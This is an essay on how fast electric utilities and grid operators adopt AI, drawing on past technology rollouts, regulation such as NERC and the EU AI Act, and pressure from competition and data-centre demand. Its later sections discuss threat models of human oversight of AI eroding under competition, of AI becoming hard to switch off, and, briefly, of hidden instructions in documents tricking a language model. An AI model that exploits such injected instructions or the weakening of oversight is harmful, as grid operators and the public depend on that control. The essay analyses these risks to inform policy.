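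AI could spread faster than most of these technologies. Much of it runs on computers that a company already owns or can rent, so the company doesn't have to wait for its meters or relays to wear out. In Rose and Joskow's terms, the company has an opportunity to adopt almost every year. Vendors can also add AI to a program that a utility already uses, and the utility may then get it in a routine update without separately deciding to adopt it.

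AI can also write the code that connects it to other systems. Such connections caused many of the delays in the table, but the time saved depends on how much of the delay was programming. Xcel hasn't published a breakdown of its six years, but if half had gone on work that AI could do ten times faster, the project would have taken 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 years. Even instant programming would have left three years, some of which would have gone on training and field checks.

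The main reason to expect AI to spread more slowly is that its behaviour is harder to verify. If a system works correctly in all of n independent trials, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A program that forecasts demand every hour makes that many predictions in 125 days, although neighbouring hours aren't fully independent. If an AI adviser handles one real emergency a month, the same test would take 250 years.

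Simulated emergencies could supply the trials much sooner, provided they resemble real ones. But a model can behave differently when conditions change, and the trials may have to start over when a vendor updates it. Changes to Oconee's digital platform added work to its NRC review, and AI vendors tend to update their products much more often.

Regulators rarely demand such proof for office tools, so the features that speed AI adoption should matter most in office work and planning. For software that controls equipment, the difficulty of testing should matter most. Software that advises operators falls between these uses, and either factor could matter more there.

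### What lags the record supports

The next table separates the time one organisation needs to adopt software from the time a whole sector needs. The middle column gives the time from a company's commitment or announcement to the first use of the software. The last column gives the time from early use, or from a legal order, to use by half of the sector.

| Level of use | One organisation | Half of the sector |
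|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5 months to 1 year for recent AI tools | About 4 years for hospital records, 10 for smart meters |
| Planning | About 2 years for Xcel's demand forecasts | Unknown |
| Advice to operators | 2 to 6 years | 10 years for scheduling; unknown for grid sensors |
| Unattended control | 5½ to 8 years for reactor protection | At most 12 years for train braking, more than 20 for digital relays |

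Each range comes from only one to three past cases and is not a confidence interval. The figures for single organisations are probably the better guide to AI, because companies will still have to connect, test and learn new systems. The figures for whole sectors depend more on grants, mandates and how long old equipment lasts, which may not apply to AI.

In office work, AI may spread faster than even the short end of the sector range, because hospitals had to replace their paper records, while an AI tool can search files that are already digital. Planning tools could spread almost as fast, but there is less evidence for this. For AI that advises operators, two to six years per organisation is a reasonable starting estimate. Better coding tools might reduce the lower figure to about a year where the AI needs few connections to other systems.

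The range is widest for unattended control because it covers different kinds of tasks. An AI system with a narrow job and a standard test could enter service in a couple of years, especially if a utility can try it on one line first. A system that runs a regional grid has no close precedent in the table. Its adoption could take longer than that of digital relays, or a government could order its use after an emergency, as happened with train braking. Competitive sectors may also move faster than any of these figures suggest.

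## Does slow adoption reduce the risk from AI?

A utility that takes two to six years to give its control-room staff an AI adviser avoids the adviser's mistakes during those years. Whether the utility is safer afterwards depends on what people learn in the meantime. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about this. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as "normal technology", a tool like electricity or the internet that will spread slowly and that people can keep under control.

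### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The argument starts with the stages by which a new technology spreads. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies build products with it, organisations adopt the products one at a time, and use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so a sudden advance in research doesn't cause an equally sudden change in how people work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess after only a few hours of practice against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades.

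Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on adoption are strictest where mistakes would do the most harm. A complex model may meet conditions in use that nobody thought to test, so organisations want to see it work on minor tasks before they rely on it for important ones. Regulators enforce some of this caution, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's benefits and dangers to come mainly from its deployment, so slow deployment would mean that harm also appears gradually. People could notice failures while they were still small, and change the designs, the rules or their own habits. The economic effects would take decades, though they present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

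Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them. The list includes predictions of crime, insurance claims and child abuse. Most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression with a small number of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and none of the systems uses transformers, the design behind today's language models.

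"AI as Normal Technology" also describes a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so this input is an excellent clue in old records, but it is nearly useless in practice because a doctor who has prescribed them doesn't need the warning. A utility could make the same mistake by training a model to predict transformer failures on records that show whether somebody had already ordered a replacement.

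The sepsis tool shows why caution is sensible, but it is poor evidence that caution works, because hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness became clear. The safety limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe should have stopped it earlier.

### How well the utility cases fit

Much of the utility record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Reactor owners took years to install digital protection systems, control room operators made little use of the grid sensors they had, and utilities use the newer generative tools mostly for documents and plans. Relays act without an operator, but they fit too, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to build narrow automatic tools for the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as parts of reactor control, and to leave people in charge of the whole system.

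The causes of delay fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. System operators were late with hourly line ratings mainly because of software and market connections, and Xcel spent much of its six years on data and connections. If safety concerns caused most of the delay, the most dangerous software would probably wait longest. Delays from late vendors and old databases don't depend on how dangerous the software is, and they could shrink quickly if AI gets good at writing the connections. The protection that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would then be weaker than the past record suggests.

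Utilities also accepted neural networks for demand forecasting in the 1990s, even though those forecasts had financial consequences. A utility soon learns whether its forecast was right, but a court may wait years to find out whether a prediction about a defendant was correct, and the defendant may demand an explanation. All of the roughly 50 uses on Narayanan and Kapoor's list concern people, so the list may reflect the difficulty of checking such predictions more than the nature of high-stakes work in general.

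The expectation that a system must first prove itself on less critical tasks works for a program that does one job with increasing authority, as Xcel planned for its fault-isolating software. But a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs. If it drafts letters for two years without a serious error, the utility still learns very little about how it would handle a failing substation.

### Which rules bind and which only advise

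Rules could keep AI out of dangerous roles even if the other obstacles disappeared. But few binding rules deal specifically with AI in operational technology, and the strongest of them does not yet apply.

| Measure | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from nine security agencies | Advice | Published in December 2025 |
| NERC's cybersecurity standards | Binding on high-voltage grid companies | In force, but not specific to AI |
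| NERC's work on AI tools | None yet | Planned for 2027 to 2029 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Binding | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| European Commission's guidelines on that category | Advice | Draft of May 2026 |

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* is joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partners from five other countries. The NSA (2025), a partner, announced it on 3 December 2025. Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. The agencies also want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to remain able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They prefer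 sending data out from the control network to an AI system over giving the system a permanent connection into the network.

Utilities aren't legally required to follow any of this advice, and one that does may get less protection than it expects from having a person involved. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that someone who must approve every action tends to start approving them without scrutiny, and MISO's staff already have too little time to check each choice their scheduling software makes. CISA and ASD's ACSC themselves warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They also report that machine learning is already present at the equipment level, where some modern controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

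NERC's standards bind American grid companies once FERC approves them. The cybersecurity standards cover important control-room computers whether or not they run AI, but they don't set out how well an AI adviser must perform. NERC's August draft of the *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists AI tools among the main subjects of the next three years, along with data centres and cloud computing. None of the nine projects NERC expects to finish before it changes its procedures in 2027 is about AI in control rooms. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, Buchanan (2026) told companies in July that NERC is also reviewing whether its cybersecurity standards can cope with new technology, including AI.

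The European Union's AI Act goes further, classing an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. The maker must then manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it, among other duties. These requirements were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

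The same regulation narrows the category. A system now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and not if its sole purpose is efficiency, convenience or better performance. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the route into the category as "a narrow gateway". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page based on the draft guidelines, gives examples:

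| Treated as high-risk | Not treated as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, as one safeguard among several |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking water system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting electricity demand |

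The two electricity examples in the top row are hard to tell apart. Both systems look for problems in live data and leave the decision to a person. The European Commission distinguishes them by whether the grid's safe operation depends on the system, but that can change as operators get used to the warnings and stop looking for problems themselves. A system that forecasts short-term imbalances between supply and demand is also not high-risk under the guidelines, though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

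Most of the AI uses that American utilities have announced would not count as high-risk in Europe. New York's inquiry requires utilities to report their AI systems but doesn't restrict their use. At nuclear plants, the NRC's licensing rules apply to safety equipment of any kind. Elsewhere, companies' own caution and the difficulty of installing software are the main things keeping AI away from the controls.

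### When a delay is worth its cost

Delaying an AI system helps when testing, rules or designs improve in the meantime, or when someone else's failure reveals a danger. If a utility waits three years and nobody learns anything, it loses three years of the system's benefits and avoids three years of its accidents. That is worthwhile only if the system does more harm than good, in which case the utility shouldn't install it later either.

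Even a useful delay has a price, and hourly line ratings give an idea of the scale. The independent monitor of MISO's market, whose estimate FERC published, put the extra cost to customers of lacking these and emergency ratings at about $250 million a year. For a one-year delay at that price to pay for itself,

(reduction in the chance of an accident) × (cost of the accident) > $250 million

If the accident would cost $10 billion, the extra year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 2.5 percentage points over the life of the software. For a $1 billion accident, the year would have to lower the chance by 25 points, which is hardly possible unless the software was very dangerous to begin with. For a $100 billion accident, a quarter of a point is enough. People who fear a catastrophe can therefore reasonably accept long delays that would be wasteful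 if they were worried only about ordinary faults.

The benefits of MISO's own delay are probably far smaller than its cost, because other companies had already used such ratings safely for decades. The $250 million may overstate the loss to society, since some of the customers' money probably went to power plants as higher profits. An AI system's benefits could also be much larger or smaller than those of better line ratings.

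Waiting for others to go first has worked at least once, when problems at early supercritical power stations discouraged other utilities from buying their own. But it worked only because some utilities bought early and their problems became known. After Oconee, most American reactor owners waited for somebody else to go first, so they had little new experience to learn from. A sector learns more if a few companies adopt early and report their problems than if all of them wait equally long.

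Some lessons about AI also go out of date. Tests of a model on sale in 2026 may be of little use in judging the one a utility installs in 2029. But good simulations of emergencies, a reliable way to switch the system off and a clear log of its actions should stay useful when the model changes.

Even if utilities learn nothing new during the delay, adopting AI slowly lets them keep staff who can run the grid without it, at least until those staff retire. CISA and its partners warn that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

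### Attackers and slow patching

Slow adoption by utilities does not delay attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use slow adoption to explain why AI should change the labour market gradually, but argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They name power grids among the systems that lack adequate defences.

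Slow updating makes this worse. Engineers can't restart a control system whenever a vendor releases a fix, so known weaknesses stay open. Let T be the number of days between updates and e the number of days attackers need to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. If flaws become public at random times and e is smaller than T, the average time for which each one leaves the utility open to attack is

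(T − e)² / 2T

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a utility updates its software once a year and attackers need 60 days to exploit a flaw, so the utility is exposed for an average of 127 days per flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the average rises to 178. For a company that updates every 30 days, the same change raises average exposure from zero to about ten days. In this example, updating monthly reduces exposure far more than keeping attackers at their old speed would.

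Regulation has also held back some security improvements. Virtualization, which lets one machine run several separate computers as software, has been common in office computing for many years, but it was not until March 2026 that FERC (2026) approved standards designed to let grid companies adopt it. FERC expected significant security benefits. The Energy Central opinion article *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that the rules still effectively forbid companies to run important control systems in the cloud, making some of them less secure. NERC's project on cloud services has a 2023 project number, and in August 2026 NERC estimated that its experts would finish drafting by December.

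Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the 2025 essay they proposed early-warning systems, mandatory failure reports, whistleblower protections and incentives for defenders to use AI. The later essay adds AI-assisted trial attacks on power grids and rewards for people who report flaws. They point out that long before language models, programs found software flaws far better than unaided humans could, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

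That history comes mostly from browsers and operating systems, whose makers can send out a fix overnight. A utility that uses AI to find a hundred flaws still has to test and install a hundred fixes, and installation was already the slow part. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have so far done too little to build resilience. Their reply is a sound plan, but grids don't yet have the protection it describes.

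Connecting AI to equipment slowly helps protect against attackers, because every connection gives them another way in. An intruder can trick a language model with instructions hidden in the documents it reads, which is impossible with an electromechanical relay. Utilities would therefore be safest if they installed security fixes quickly and gave AI authority slowly. But the same engineers and test systems often handle both, so a company that is slow at one tends to be slow at the other.

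### AI that arrives without a purchase decision

The delays in Xcel's record began when the company decided to buy something, but AI can also arrive in equipment that a utility already owns or buys for another reason. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that vendors are adding models that predict changes in the grid's frequency. They expect future devices to use AI to help with engineering and to modify control.

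A commission that reviews the purchase of a new relay may never learn that next year's update will include an AI model. European law could also fail to cover such an update. AI systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the law's high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could make many small changes, none of them clearly significant.

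Employees also bring in AI. An engineer under pressure might ask a public chatbot how to set a relay, and the answer could be used on the grid even if the utility has never adopted an AI system. Asking can also cause harm if the engineer attaches a network diagram. The agencies consider such diagrams highly valuable to attackers and advise companies not to share sensitive data with models that outsiders host.

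Utilities can limit the risk from both routes. The agencies advise them to write contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, report signs that the AI gives bad advice, and let the operator switch it off. Large utilities have the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but a small municipal utility may have to accept the standard product. Checks made just before a change takes effect offer wider protection, because they work without knowing the source of an error. A technician who tests a relay with a simulated fault may catch a bad setting whether an engineer or a chatbot suggested it. Advice given to operators during an emergency isn't tested this way, so hidden AI is more dangerous there.

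### Devices outside the utility's control

Some of the AI that affects a grid will run in data centres that grid companies don't own. When a fault briefly lowers the voltage, a data centre may switch to its own backup power to protect its computers. If several large ones do so together, the grid can lose hundreds of megawatts of demand within seconds, leaving it with too much supply. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026), prepared for publication in May, deals with losses of demand that planning studies did not predict.

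Home batteries could cause the opposite problem, a sudden jump in demand. If one company's software manages 200,000 batteries and each can draw five kilowatts, together they can add 1,000 megawatts of demand, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. An AI program could cause such a jump by charging them all when the price fell. A utility's long approval process doesn't protect against this, because the utility doesn't buy the program and might never review it.

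NERC plans to widen its criteria for who must follow its standards to include large loads, according to the American Public Power Association. Its proposed definitions cover sites used mainly for computing, including AI training and cryptocurrency mining (PJM, 2026). The change would let NERC regulate data centres as electricity customers, whatever software they use to manage their demand.

Smaller devices are harder to bring under such rules. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC found the grid depends increasingly on systems it classes as low-impact, including smaller solar, wind and battery plants. Each may be harmless alone, but thousands running the same software could fail together, like the four identical channels of a reactor's protection system. Home batteries are smaller still, but a local utility can limit how fast they change their output as a condition of connecting them.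 That limit would work against a faulty AI program as well as a faulty conventional one, provided it is built into the device's hardware, where the program can't alter it.

### A long wait followed by a rush

A sector that has put off a decision for years may have to make it in a hurry, as happened with automatic train braking after the Chatsworth crash. The railways had years to carry out the order to install it, because they had tens of thousands of miles of track to equip. An AI adviser that runs on existing computers could be installed faster, so an order to use it could take effect before anyone had tested it properly.

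NERC's recent work on data centres shows that the pace of rule-making can change abruptly. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026), NERC accepted the first request for a standard in March 2026 and aimed to complete a set of standards by the end of the year, a pace it calls "the speed of risk". That leaves little time for mistakes. Industry members vote on each draft, and in 2026 they rejected 82 per cent on the first ballot and 59 per cent on the third. Before December 2022, they rejected 46 per cent on the third. A hurried standard might need several corrections, although leaving large data centres outside the rules for another three years could be worse.

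The EU's new start date could cause a different kind of rush. Systems in service before 2 December 2027 are largely exempt, so a private utility planning a high-risk system has a reason to install it before then, with less testing than it would otherwise do. It is unclear whether the exemption saves enough to change any utility's plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety regulation would be harder if AI adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene in time, and they recommend watching how quickly new uses spread. As of 2025, they had seen no example of rapid AI adoption in consequential work.

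A utility can test an AI adviser before giving it any authority. It can run the adviser on live data for several years without showing operators the advice, then compare its recommendations with the operators' decisions and the results. Replaying past emergencies would also test it on the rare cases that matter most. The company would then know a good deal about the adviser's mistakes before an order or a crisis forced a decision. But years of testing cost money before the program does anything useful, and utility commissions have often been reluctant to approve software whose benefits a company can't quantify.

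## Will rising demand and competition override the caution?

A utility that tests an AI adviser for several years before trusting it gives up the adviser's benefits in the meantime. A monopoly can accept that delay because its customers can't switch to a rival. In a competitive industry, a rival might adopt the same program immediately, and the cautious company could lose customers before it finished testing. Some researchers expect this pressure to erode human control of AI throughout the economy, including in critical infrastructure.

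### How competition could remove human checks

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how competition might override caution. Companies start by giving AI small jobs, such as writing emails, and people check the results carefully. After months or years without a correction, managers drop the checks to save money. They then give the AI broader tasks that require more power, such as access to bank accounts or the authority to hire and fire staff. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to their competitors. Hendrycks makes clear that the story is hypothetical, but a sensible manager could take each of these steps.

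*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to expect it. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and follow labour laws that don't apply to software. Once a company expects to automate a job, it has less reason to train people for it, so it may soon have nobody who can do the job without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they can't compete.

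Competition can even lead companies to drop a check that is worth its cost. Suppose a freight company uses AI to make 10,000 routing decisions a year and pays $10 to have a person review each one, or $100,000 in all. Without the review, one decision in 100,000 would cause an accident costing $2 million. That averages one accident every ten years, or $200,000 a year, so the review saves twice what it costs. But a rival that drops the review has about a 74 per cent chance of going three years without an accident (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74). During those years it spends $100,000 a year less and can cut its prices, which customers notice without seeing the added risk.

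Companies have cut corners under this kind of pressure before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of Boeing, which was competing with Airbus to release a more fuel-efficient aircraft. Boeing added software meant to make the plane more stable, but the testing and pilot training were inadequate, and two crashes killed 346 people. Aviation is among the most closely regulated industries, so regulation evidently doesn't always remove the pressure.

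A utility that buys cautiously may still get a model that was released in a hurry, because AI developers face competition too. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Some people inside the companies are also worried. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

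Rinehart (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the race to release new models also gives developers a strong incentive to build better alignment tools, which help make a model behave as intended. This incentive should be strongest for faults that customers notice quickly and weaker for an AI adviser that fails only in rare emergencies, because a buyer might use it for years before discovering the fault.

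### The objection to learning from old technologies

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion question whether past technologies are a guide to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online essay, argues that slow adoption reflects institutions and reveals little about the technology they are adopting. It also rejects the comparison with electricity in favor of social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. More broadly, it argues that people who always predict continuity, because past predictions of a sharp break were wrong, could never foresee a real one.

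That objection is fair against claims about how much AI will eventually change, but weaker against a forecast of when utilities will adopt it, because such a forecast has to estimate how slowly institutions move. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The comparison with smartphones also suits some uses better than others. An engineer can start asking a chatbot for help in an afternoon, but nobody can connect a program to a utility's switches that quickly.

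*Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic review of the slow-diffusion view, suggests two ways the view could fail. AI might adapt itself to a job, so organisations wouldn't have to rearrange their work around it. That could shorten the work on data and connections that took up much of Xcel's six years. Alternatively, a few early adopters might ignore the usual caution, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and outcompete companies that follow the rules.

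Newcomers mostly can't compete with a utility on the local network the way Uber competed with taxis, because they can't put up a second set of poles and wires. They have more room elsewhere in the electricity system. A start-up can manage home batteries, a data centre can build its own power plant, and generating companies already compete to sell electricity. AI could therefore gain control of much of the equipment that affects the grid while the utility remains cautious.

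### Pressure on a company without rivals

A monopoly utility has less to gain from AI than a competitive company does. If AI saves it $10 million a year on operations, it can usually keep the money only until the commission next reviews its prices, and then the savings go to customers. If the software causes a blackout, the utility faces an investigation and may have to pay some of the cost from its profits. Its managers therefore have good reason to wait before adopting AI.

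Regulators can affect whether demand and competition override utilities' caution. The National Academies' *The Power of Change* (2016) concludes that regulators will have to give utilities incentives to take a full part in innovation. Regulators can also issue orders, as FERC did with hourly line ratings, and they can use the same power to hold back a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but that this is hard beyond one country's borders. The paper is about rivalry between countries, so its warning applies more to AI developers than to utilities, most of which answer to one national government.

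Utilities without competitors can still come under pressure from rising demand, emergencies, and grids that are becoming too complex for staff to run by hand.

### Demand from data centres

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres' electricity use would grow by roughly 16 per cent a year, from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 1,000 by 2030. The agency also named delays in grid connections as one limit on that growth, so data-centre developers have a strong interest in getting utilities to move faster.

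On 18 June 2026 FERC voted unanimously to order the six regional system operators under its jurisdiction to defend or change their rules for connecting large loads (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load*). One aim was to stop utilities and AI companies from shifting the cost of new infrastructure onto ordinary customers (Tamborrino and Kirkland 2026, *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*). Commissioner David LaCerte warned, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

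In October, however, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

By 19 November all six operators had replied with proposals. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, lists their terms. Gayed's newsletter is written for investors and promotes the shares of a company that makes grid equipment, so its predictions deserve caution, but its dates and terms are easy to check against the filings. Several operators would offer large loads a "non-firm" service, which the operator may interrupt. Four of them set a market price at which they would automatically cut those customers' power:

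| System operator | Date of proposal | Price that triggers a cut, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| ISO New England | 13 November | $250 |
| PJM | 16 November | None |
| MISO | 16 November | $100 |
| CAISO | 16 November | None |
| NYISO | 16 November | $200 |
| SPP | 18 and 19 November | $25 |

PJM would instead require customers on its faster services to reduce their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A customer would lose the service for 120 days after one failure and permanently after a second. PJM also proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Gayed says that is about half the current time.

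Six system operators submitted proposals within five months, which is quick even though FERC extended their deadline in August. But FERC still has to rule on the proposals, and most will also need new software, the same need that delayed hourly line ratings.

None of the terms Gayed lists requires AI. PJM announced its AI tool for checking applications in April 2025, more than a year before FERC's orders, so the orders can't have caused that project. But they could make such tools much harder to do without. Suppose 20 engineers have 720 projects to study and a total of 36,000 working hours a year. If they have two years, they can spend 100 hours on each project. If they have one year, they can spend only 50, and software has to do the rest. PJM has no competitor for this work, but a deadline could reduce human checking much as a competitor would.

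Rules meant to speed up grid connections don't guarantee faster results, with or without AI. Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean energy companies, found in June that grid operators had made significant progress in reforming how they connect power plants, but it had no evidence yet that they were processing applications more quickly (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*).

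The pressure towards unattended control is stronger at the data centres. A member of staff could respond to PJM's instruction within five minutes, but with a 120-day suspension at stake, most owners would probably prefer to automate the response. Cuts could be frequent in SPP's region, where the $25 trigger is slightly below the $27 at which one efficient gas plant in New York could offer power. A simple program can switch a site to batteries. Choosing which computing jobs to pause is more complicated, and companies such as Emerald AI already sell software for it. FERC's orders may therefore do more to automate data centres than the control room.

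### What a blackout can change in two months

On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and their loss pushed the voltage higher still. Modern wind and solar plants have electronics that can actively help steady the voltage, but under a rule dating from 2000, most of Spain's wind and solar plants didn't do so. Officials and companies had discussed a new rule for years before the national regulator approved one in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout.

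The blackout sped up the decision far more than it sped up the work that followed. Each plant still had to set up and test its controls before it could provide the new service. Similarly, the Chatsworth crash sped up the decision to adopt automatic braking on American railways far more than the work of installing it. Spain has less work to do because many of the plants already have suitable equipment.

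Spain's new rule gives more work to automatic controls, because a plant has to correct its voltage faster than an operator could telephone instructions. But these are conventional controls with a narrow task, like relays. After an emergency, regulators are likely to require whatever engineers have already tested and can buy, and in 2025 that wasn't AI. A regulator could require AI controllers just as quickly after the next large blackout if vendors are selling well-tested ones by then. Political pressure might lead a government to choose AI controllers even if the only ones on sale are poorly tested.

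### Too many devices and too few people

Running a grid also takes more decisions than it used to. A traditional operator directs a few hundred large power stations. Suppose a utility instead coordinates 10,000 batteries, chargers and solar plants, and each needs a new instruction every 15 minutes, or 40,000 decisions an hour in total. Five operators who each approved one every 30 seconds would get through 600 an hour, so they would have to leave more than 98 per cent to software.

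Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to oversee AI closely to fail because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Limits set in advance, like those on relays, could keep 10,000 batteries safe without anyone approving each decision. They would work less well for a program that has to weigh many goals at once across a region, because engineers may not be able to write limits that rule out every dangerous combination.

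A shortage of staff could make the problem worse. Gold and colleagues found that utilities lacked people with the skills to use smart meter data, and Kulveit and colleagues' point about training suggests how such a gap can grow. If a control room has 30 operators and three retire each year, a utility that stops hiring for four years because it expects AI to help will have 18 left. If the AI then disappoints, the utility can't quickly replace the missing operators, because new ones need time to learn the job, and it might have to rely on the software before anyone has shown that it is ready.

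Once AI runs part of a grid, switching the AI off may threaten the power supply. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses power grids as an example of infrastructure where people may be unwilling to take that risk. The security agencies' advice to keep a manual or conventional backup addresses this problem, but a company looking for savings may well cut a backup that nobody uses.

### What competition did to nuclear plants and to research

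From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies, which earn money only from the power they sell. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) link deregulation and the mergers that came with it to a 10 per cent improvement in the reactors' operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. They valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year in the 2011 working paper of the same title.

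American utilities cut their spending on research and development by 78.6 per cent in aggregate after states restructured their markets, according to Sanyal and Cohen's *Powering Progress* (2009), which uses data from 1990 to 2000. Some companies made cuts earlier, when they only expected restructuring. Spending recovered once the shape of the new market became clear, then fell again when legislators passed the laws. Basic research fell especially abruptly. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the electric and gas industry cut it by two thirds between 1995 and 1996.

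These results are compatible because a shorter outage brings in money within the year, while research may take ten years to produce anything useful and competitors can often copy the result. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells $1.2 million of electricity a day, so an owner that finishes refuelling ten days early earns an extra $12 million that year. A regulated utility had less reason to hurry because it could usually recover its costs from customers however long refuelling took. As a monopoly, it could also pass research costs on to customers and share the findings without helping a rival.

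Some of the improvement at nuclear plants may be due to the mergers. By the time of the study, three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity, and a company with many reactors can spread good methods among them even without competition. Research may also have suffered less than the fall in spending suggests. A review, *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, finds that research became more productive after the reforms, though it warns that less basic research could hold back radical innovation in the long run.

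The two studies together suggest that competition would lead companies to buy AI tools with a quick return sooner, but to spend less on tests that benefit everyone. Suppose a three-year trial of an AI adviser costs $5 million, and the results would be worth $1 million to each of 20 companies. The trial is worth four times its cost to the industry, but no single company would pay for it. EPRI solved this problem for neural-network forecasting by sharing the cost among utilities. More competition would make such cost-sharing harder to sustain, even as AI made it more valuable.

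Constellation's slow replacement of the safety controls at Limerick fits this interpretation. The company sells its power in competitive markets, but a digital safety system takes more than a decade to pay for itself.

### Reasons to think caution will hold

So far, pressure has sped up planning and paperwork much more than unattended control. This may be because utilities feel the pressure most where the queues are longest, or because they are still in the first part of the sequence Hendrycks describes, in which companies begin with small tasks and careful checks. Either would produce the same pattern for the first few years, so the current pattern can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether utilities that have used a tool for several years without trouble start to review less of its work.

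Utilities also stay responsible for what their software does. A company can't usually satisfy a commission by blaming its vendor for a blackout, and *Lab vs. Life* lists liability among the forces that could slow adoption even without new rules. Liability is a strong deterrent when an accident is sudden and its cause is obvious, but a weaker one when a planning tool's mistake causes trouble years later, particularly if the utility can't reconstruct what the tool did. Liability could also encourage adoption, because if most utilities use an AI adviser, the lawyers for a utility that has a blackout without one may have to explain why it didn't use one.

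A serious accident could reverse the trend towards AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, each loss of human control leads to another, and society drifts towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and sometimes change course after a single shocking event.

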